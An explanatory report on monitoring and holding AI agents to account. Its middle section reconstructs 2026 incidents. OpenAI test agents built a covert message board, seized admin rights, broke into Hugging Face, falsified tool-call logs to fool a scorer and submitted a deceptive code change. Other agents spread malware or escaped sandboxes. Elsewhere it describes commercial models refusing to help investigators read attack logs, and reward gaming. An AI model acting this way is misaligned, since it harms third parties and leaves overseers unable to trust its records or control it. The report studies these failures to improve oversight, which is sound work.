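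That point is usually the last step. A rule that always chose the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best such rule. The methods they tested did not improve on it for failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data. A high published score may mean very little for a refund agent, whose mistakes are often failures to act.

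The quality of the trace also matters. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) notes that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reported gains of up to 76.5% when traces included what each agent received as well as what it produced. According to *ReCast* (2026), 175 failed runs from that benchmark averaged 25.1 steps, and the longest had 59. These traces are still short compared with the hundreds of tool calls a coding agent can make in one turn.

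The amount of computation required also limits how widely a company can use these methods. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that most existing methods need either heavy computation or training data with the faulty steps already labelled. The shop could run such a method on its 58 remaining alarms, but probably not on every conversation.

### When several agents share the work

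If the shop adds separate agents for complaints and deliveries, a fault can start with one agent and cause harm through another. Suppose the complaints agent wrongly saves a note that a customer is entitled to free returns, and the refund agent reads it a month later. The record of the refund agent's run contains the payment but not the mistake. To trace the mistake, the shop must keep the complaints agent's conversation for as long as the note exists, even if it might otherwise have deleted it sooner. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this for any conversation that feeds into memory.

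Delegation also spreads faults. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which errors spread further as the chain of agents grew longer, and in which simply retrying a task repeated the same error. In another study they cite, agents had the most trouble recovering when a tool returned plausible but wrong data without an error message. Each later agent may process the bad data correctly, so every step after the first looks reasonable.

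Sometimes no individual step is faulty. Suppose each of the shop's three agents may pay up to €200 without approval. A customer complains about a €450 order, and the refund agent pays €150 for a damaged item, the complaints agent pays €150 as a goodwill gesture, and the delivery agent pays €150 because the parcel was late. Together they have refunded the entire order without anyone's approval, although each payment was within the rules.

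A monitor that checks one payment at a time would miss this. Checking every pair of the day's 100,000 actions would take about five billion comparisons and still miss combinations of three. It is more practical to group actions by something they share, such as the order number, and limit each group's total. This works only for combinations the shop has thought of, and only if all three agents record the order number the same way.

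Nian and colleagues write that when agents jointly cause an outcome, an auditor has to reconstruct a network of interactions instead of a single chain of responsibility. For the €450 order, that network would include the three agents, the person who set each limit, and the missing rule that should have connected them.

### Is somebody always responsible?

Shah and Kathrotia cite a proof that, above a certain level of autonomy, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once, whatever audits a company adds. The proof is in *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026). It concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents keep reacting to each other. The requirements are:

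- **Causation:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility.
- **Foresight:** a participant's share of responsibility can't exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome.
- **Significance:** at least one participant must bear more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score of any agent in such a loop, and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. They argue that nobody in that loop can predict its outcome with a probability above 1 − A. Under the foresight requirement, the shares therefore add up to at most n(1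 − A). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if:

A > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of one employee and two agents, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% that none of them bears. Better records don't reduce that remainder, because they don't change what anyone could have predicted at the time.

The threshold is very high for an agent that a company would keep using. In a loop of three, every agent would have to act, more than two-thirds of the time, in ways its supervisor would not approve. None of the three systems that Tibebu and Shemtaga work through crosses the threshold as first described. Their hospital example scores 0.175, and the third system has no loop. Their trading example scores 0.621 and crosses the threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy. They also tested 3,000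 simulated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

The foresight requirement is a bigger problem, because it can fail even when no AI is involved. Suppose an employee carelessly makes a payment that has a 1% chance of going to the wrong customer, and it does. She was the only person involved, but because she could have predicted the error with a probability of only 1%, she bears at most 1% of the responsibility under this requirement, and nobody bears the other 99%. Courts usually ask whether a sensible person would have guarded against the risk, not whether the harm was likely. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that responsibility can be fully assigned below the threshold excludes such cases by assuming that the participants' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1.

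The main proof also has a gap. An inequality in the appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but the final limit of 1 − A leaves that term out, so the impossibility doesn't follow for common outcomes. If 90% of parcels arrive late almost regardless of what the agents do, anyone can predict that a parcel will be late and be right about 90% of the time, however unpredictable the agents are.

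Finally, the proof requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. The appendix argues that every loop has one, but it leaves out people outside the loop whose decisions affect it. A manager who sets the refund limit affects what the agents and employees do, even if she never takes part in a conversation. A court or regulator would probably look at her and the company first.

The theorem therefore shows that splitting responsibility according to what each participant could predict can leave some of it unassigned, not that responsibility disappears once agents become autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention one legal alternative, joint and several liability, under which each defendant can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Before anything goes wrong, the shop can also name a person to answer for the three agents' combined behaviour. Its records would then help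 her find the cause, but they wouldn't be needed to decide who is responsible.

### Has monitoring fallen behind deployment?

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building ways to monitor them. They report that the share of tools that let agents act directly, for example by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

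This evidence establishes that agents can do more damage, but it reveals less about how well companies monitor them. The growth in tools doesn't show how many of those tools are monitored, and a two-hour delay at one company may not be typical. The public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined suggest that at least some form of monitoring or tracing is common.

Their concern about cost also applies more to some parts of monitoring than to others. They call the cost of keeping and processing a complete log impractical, but Shah and Kathrotia's estimates suggest that compact records are cheap to store unless they include screenshots. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers suggests that automated checks can become cheap too. The cost of human review is the hardest to reduce. It grows with the number of false alarms, and the tests on service agents suggest that monitors still miss many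 quiet failures.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies log less detail for routine work and monitor high-stakes agents more heavily. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. They say companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They also call for a shared format for traces, with privacy protections built in from the start.

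They consider the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of watching them, and answer that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. That is true, but restrictions also leave reviewers less to judge. If the payment system refuses any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above €200 without a manager's approval, the three agents can't refund the €450 order between them, and nobody has to search the record for cases like it. Reviewers can then spend their time on mistakes that no fixed limit would stop, such as refunding the wrong customer.

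## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about the records?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Both companies later published reconstructions of the incident based on their logs, and OpenAI let outside researchers read some of its logs. The faults in this incident arose without anyone planting them, unlike those in most tests of logging systems.

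METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

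Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own test on 20 July.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but the behaviour that led there had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent posted the first message in the package store on 12 May. People or monitoring tools at OpenAI then noticed something wrong on four occasions:

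- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the store offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
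- On 19 July another alert started the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI failed to act on them. The responders to the 27 June alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance were still not apparent to the leaders in charge of detection and response. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July, 23 days after the alert.

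OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning, in which many of them openly discussed what they were doing. It had mainly monitored the reasoning of coding agents used inside the company, and had monitored research tests like this one much less.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

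*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports the same sequence of events, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Nine days after the agents first got in, the companies identified the attacker by comparing two independent sets of records.

OpenAI could probably have found out about the attack sooner. When it later gathered transcripts for METR, it searched for Hugging Face's web domain, among other things. A similar search on 16 July might have turned up the attack, although someone would have had to read the results, because agents also mention Hugging Face in legitimate work.

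### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and connecting several of them exposed the attack. Detection took most of a weekend. The agents first obtained data from a production server early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access about two and a half days later, on Monday 13 July.

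noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security system had raised signals before then, but that the company didn't give them a high enough priority or connect them in time. SANS, a security training organisation, likewise notes that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

The fullest account from the victim's side is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. This total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher, but the summary doesn't estimate by how much. Most of the evidence came from an outside server that the agents had used as a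 base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own platform.

Few victims will get an attacker's own logs. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own platform, which begin when the agents reached it.

### Reading the logs with language models

One person reading for seven hours a day, at 30 seconds per action, would need about 21 working days to read 17,600 actions. Many of the actions were unreadable at first because the agents had split up and encrypted their data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key. SANS adds that the log was full of agents' monologues and of test code that resembled malware.

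Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

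METR had far more material. It reduced the records to a usable form in several steps:

1. The part of the package store that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. Agents had started their messages with "zz", and selecting those left about 1.2 million.
2. Most of these were fragments of files. Reassembling them produced about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and the unsorted remainder probably contained a few thousand more.
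3. OpenAI searched its test transcripts for the name of the message board and found 1,196 runs. Together with an earlier selection, this gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.
4. METR traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them.
5. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

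The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. To check the coverage of their data, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but because many transcripts were incomplete, the data covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

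The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only a small part. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

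For this work, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but doubts that it would have noticed one. Using a second model from another developer might have exposed some of the errors, at least where the two disagreed.

### Records that the agents had altered

Agents that expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts looked for ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which a recorded tool call or its result was false. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

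All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. But its search had missed some, including one by the agent that started the message board, and METR can't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents' reasoning often revealed the experiments. They discussed the falsification openly and apparently didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. In these cases, the stated reasoning was good evidence that the record of an agent's actions was wrong, though such reasoning is weak evidence that an agent behaved well.

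OpenAI gives a different account, writing that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. METR couldn't address the difference because it hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. But METR's finding is more specific, with a count and examples from transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

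The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, but it had no transcripts from the days after 13 July. METR thinks tampering is unlikely. Investigators could have checked for it if an outside witness had held regular checkpoints of the board.

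Other material was missing for reasons other than deliberate tampering. When OpenAI's system reset an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, the reset also removed recent activity from the transcript. The copy of the board also didn't include messages that agents had exchanged through other services.

### The same attack, two explanations

Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already convinced that their own task had no solution.

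The commands in Hugging Face's logs are consistent with agents looking for either solutions or information about the scorer, because an agent would search the same private datasets in either case. METR's evidence is more direct, but it reached METR through unreliable analysis agents, and OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that are looking for information about the scorer.

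### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions. Nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

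OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment beyond the free model access. It acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in.

Wider access changed the findings. On its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied the larger set. On the third visit, the researchers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of the agents' project, was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

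According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover causes as well, including whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and to establish whether the developer's remedies would address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Failures to record, notice and report

Other incidents in 2026 had very different delays. An agent accessed Australia's portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Those dates don't show whether the operator took most of that time to notice the access or noticed early and kept quiet.

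Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. In one, a Claude agent published a malicious software package. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the PyPI software index removed it. Outsiders could remove the package quickly without knowing that an AI agent had published it.

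The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a much shorter delay. It was monitoring a test live when agents went beyond the limits set for them, and it contained them within an hour.

| Incident | Interval | Length | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | First access to cut-off by the victim | 2.5 days | Noticing and stopping |
| Hugging Face intrusion | First access to OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible | 9 days | Noticing and attribution |
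| OpenAI's message board | Alert of 27 June to complete block on the test | 23 days | Acting on an alert |
| Medicare portal | Access to the government learning of it | 84 days | Noticing and reporting combined |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest breach to public disclosure | 3–4 months | Noticing and reporting combined |
| AI Security Institute's test | Unsanctioned behaviour to containment | Under 1 hour | Noticing and stopping |

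Missing records were only a small part of the problem at OpenAI, whose logs covered most of what the agents did. The larger failures were that nobody was monitoring the transcripts for this behaviour and that people who received alerts didn't stop the test. More detailed logging wouldn't have fixed either failure, but it would have helped Hugging Face, which depended on logs from someone else's server.

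To separate these failures, a company has to publish at least three dates: when the agent acted, when somebody at the company noticed, and when the company told those affected. The Medicare dates don't include when somebody noticed. Without that date, readers can't tell whether a company took 80 days to notice and four to report, which calls for better monitoring, or four days to notice and 80 to report, which calls for a duty to report.

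### Did the changes work?

OpenAI now runs monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning behaviour, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. This addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than better detection does.

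OpenAI also paused a model built for long tasks, then restored it with monitoring that checks sequences of actions. Such monitoring could catch a series of steps that each look harmless, like the three refunds that together exceeded the shop's limit. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

There is little evidence so far that these changes work. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI had improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so it was testing the monitor on a case it already understood. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that often raises false alarms may soon get the same response as the June alert.

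A later incident is more informative, though the account comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but still took longer to stop an agent than its own 30-minute rules imply.

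The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Not all of them were successful attacks, and some of the unreported ones may have been trivial. Even so, OpenAI would have had to notice and record the more than 50 unreported incidents to count them, so its failure in those cases would be in reporting.

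## How does feedback from use change an agent's behaviour?

Most changes to a deployed agent start with something small, such as a complaint, a corrected draft or a customer who has to ask twice. Few follow an incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face. The company has to work out what each signal shows about the agent's work, then decide where to store the lesson.

### What the signals show

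Feedback signals differ in how much they convey, how soon they arrive and how often they mislead. The refund agent could receive four kinds.

| Signal | Example | What it conveys | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | A customer clicks thumbs down | Good or bad, without a reason | At once, if at all | The customer may dislike the policy, not the agent's work |
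| Correction | A staff member writes that €40 belongs on the gift card | The right action, and sometimes the reason | Hours or days later | The staff member may be wrong |
| Checked outcome | A program compares the refund with the original payments | Whether one defined result is right | Seconds to weeks later | The check may cover only part of the task |
| Later behaviour | The customer writes again about the same order | A hint that something went wrong | Minutes to months later | She may be writing for another reason |

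A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, and a five-star rating at most about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). Users also rarely rate responses. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied signals that people give without meaning to, recording the mouse movements of 59 paid workers, and their eye movements through webcams, as they read a model's answers. Using these signals raised the accuracy of a model that predicted the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%, which still left it wrong more than a third of the time. Collecting such data would also be difficult in practice, because few customers would let a shop film their eyes to improve how it handles refunds.

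Negative feedback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), whose subtitle calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal", considers two other causes, a badly written request and a refusal by the model. A refund agent can get many bad ratings for correct refusals. As an illustration, suppose it refuses 100 refunds in a day, 90 of them correctly. If 30% of the customers it correctly refused and 60% of those it wrongly refused click thumbs down, the shop gets 33 bad ratings, only 6 of them for mistakes.

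Combining signals can help. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from a shopping agent at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They treat a purchase as reliable evidence that a recommendation worked, but purchases are infrequent and come late. What customers write during the conversation is more detailed but noisier. The researchers had a language model sort these reactions into five types, and kept 8,249 examples of the first four:

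- **Implicit deduction (66%):** the customer adds a requirement that the agent could have worked out from her profile or the conversation.
- **Pure negative feedback (24%):** she rejects the recommendation without explaining how to improve it.
- **Explicit criticism (8%):** she points out that the agent ignored something she had already asked for.
- **Comparative preference (2%):** she reveals what she wants by comparing products.
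- **Topic shift or abandonment:** she changes the subject or leaves. The researchers discarded these cases because they reveal little about the recommendation.

In about two-thirds of the usable examples, the customer simply added a requirement. A company that searched its logs only for complaints would miss most of this feedback.

Each kind of feedback mainly improved what it measured. Training on purchases raised the share of cases in which the agent ranked the purchased product first from 27% to 41%, but the share of new replies that resolved the customer's objection rose only from 55% to 57%. Training on conversations raised the share of resolved objections to 60%, but the agent ranked the purchased product first in only 28% of cases. Training on purchases and then on conversations gave 42% for ranking and 60% for objections. The tests used stored conversations, and the language model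 that had labelled the feedback also judged the new replies, so the 60% may not match what real customers would think.

### Three places to store a lesson

After the coffee-machine complaint, the shop gave the agent a written rule to check the gift-card ledger. It could instead have saved a note in memory for the agent to look up, or trained the model until the agent checked the ledger without a reminder.

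| | Written rules | Memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to write, plus time for testing | Available in the next conversation | Hours at best: 1.5 to 2 for one of Cursor's models and about five for another, both described below |
| Reach | Every conversation | Conversations in which the agent finds the note, including those of other agents that share the memory | Every conversation, including unrelated ones |
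| What an auditor can read | The exact wording | The wording of each note, if the company keeps old copies | Almost nothing, so the auditor has to test the model's behaviour |
| Undoing one lesson | Restore the old wording | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Usually restore an earlier version, which also removes later lessons |

Written rules suit limits that must apply every time, such as the €200 approval rule, but they take up space in conversations where they don't matter. An auditor also can't foresee all of a rule's effects by reading it. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages was easy to understand, yet it lowered the agent's score on a coding evaluation.

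*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing changes to prompts, tool descriptions and memory policies before release, just like changes to the model. Stricter tests delay useful changes. The survey suggests strict tests for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

### A test of learning through memory

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent can learn through memory while its weights stay frozen. The test used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents and changes records in a database. The agent succeeds if the final database matches the known correct result.

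In each condition, the agent attempted every task four times, for a total of 388 conversations. In the first condition, it had no memory of earlier attempts. In the second, it was told only whether it had succeeded after each conversation, and it could save a lesson for later attempts. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
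|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, the verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain from the verdict alone is less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. These success rates are averages that include the first attempt, before the agent had any lesson about the task. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 solved tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

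The harness and its instructions limit what the agent can save:

- The agent can save a lesson only after the conversation has ended and the feedback has arrived. If it tries earlier, the harness acknowledges the request but saves nothing. This keeps confident mistakes out of the memory.
- The main lesson must have the form "WHEN this situation occurs, THEN take this action". The situation must be something the agent can observe in a conversation.
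- After a success or a correction, the agent saves a "verified rule". After a failure without a correction, it may record only what to avoid, because it doesn't know the right answer.
- When there is a correction, a program checks that the rule includes the exact tool names, amounts and other critical details. If any are missing, the program refuses to save it.
- The agent may not contradict or weaken a verified rule. If two similar situations need different actions, it can merge the two rules into one with a branch for each.

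In the coffee-machine refund example, an agent given only a verdict could save "WHEN a customer paid partly by gift card, do NOT refund only the card payment." This rules out one mistake, but the agent still has to find the right action. If it also received a correction, it could save "THEN return each amount to its source."

The results fit this explanation. Mistral Large failed 84 of the tasks on all four attempts without memory. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections in memory, but only 5 with verdicts alone. Both counts probably overstate the benefit of memory a little. Of the 13 tasks the agent solved without memory, it solved 8 only once in four attempts, so a second run without memory might well have solved a few of the 84 too.

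### How much of the gain is recall?

The agent met the same tasks four times, so it could have improved simply by remembering the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that the lessons also worked for another model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the memory built by Mistral Large. This shows that a company can replace its model and keep useful lessons, but not that the lessons help with new tasks, since the second model faced the same 97 tasks.

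The first attempts are better evidence on that point. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its memory already held lessons from many others. In that first round, Mistral Large solved only 9 tasks with corrections, compared with 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues attribute these small gains to the benchmark, whose tasks are mostly independent. The study therefore mainly measures how well an agent remembers the solution to a recurring problem. That ability is still useful to a shop that handles split payments every day.

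The agent's recall was also unreliable. After Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it repeated the success on the next attempt only 65% of the time. On the fourth attempt it still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, even though it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. The harness never added notes to the prompt automatically, so the agent had to search for the right note, recognise that it applied and follow it. An auditor who finds a note in memory therefore also needs the context-assembly record to check whether the note reached the model.

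The feedback in this study was always correct, because a program compared the database with the known answer. A shop's staff sometimes give wrong corrections, and then the ban on weakening verified rules would keep the error in place. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested, but they have released their data and test code so others can check the results.

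Spark also edits its own store by merging duplicate notes, removing old ones and writing new ones that generalise from groups of related notes. No person reviewed these steps in this study. An auditor would need a copy of the store from a given day to know what the agent could have read that day.

### How Cursor trains on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses feedback from its users to update the weights of Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the editor records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion it shows.

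Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will show nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

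Training then makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely. In its standard form, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's suggestion and R is the reward. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a in state s, and E is an average over suggestions from the current model.

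After an update, the data Cursor has already collected come from the old model, so this average no longer applies to them. To get on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current model, Cursor has to release the new version and see how programmers react, so the method needs frequent releases. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make one.

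In March 2026 the company described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
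4. It runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. If Cursor released a version after every cycle, it would release over 1,700 a year, while the shop's three updates a week add up to about 150.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. It reports that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and its post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, and Composer sometimes found ways to protect its reward without doing better work.

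The shop would struggle to copy this. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, so training needs large batches. If each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily conversations contained 5,000 tokens, again an illustrative figure, the shop would need 20 days to collect a billion tokens. The shop may also wait longer for feedback, since Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, while the coffee-machine customer took two days to complain. On a five-hour cycle, the shop would have deployed nine newer versions of the agent before she complained.

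### Training more than once on the same conversation

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to learn more from fewer conversations. The system keeps recent conversations in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so each conversation can contribute to several updates. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server can load while the model is running.

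An older version of the model wrote some of the stored replies, so the system has to correct for the difference. It multiplies each reply's effect on training by a ratio:

ρ = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote it)

If the current model is half as likely to write a reply as the model that wrote it, that reply counts half as much. The system also limits how much this ratio can affect an update, and it discards conversations after a set number of updates. With one training algorithm, performance improved as the researchers raised this number to 25, but training became unstable at 50.

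The test used 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to follow complicated instructions while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. The untrained model followed the instructions 27.2% of the time. On scenarios it had already met, the agent followed them 75.2% of the time after training with the best method, compared with 24.1% for a version that only had earlier examples in its prompt. On new scenarios, the averages were 61.2% and 28.3%.

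The best method was self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees the feedback on a reply and acts as the teacher. Training moves the ordinary model towards what the teacher would have written. This suits a refund agent in one respect, because the method can use a written complaint as well as a score.

### Prompt, weights or both?

A comparison published in November 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, suggests the opposite. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or correcting faulty queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so their results, unlike the banking study's, measure how much earlier tasks help with new ones.

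| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 37.0% |
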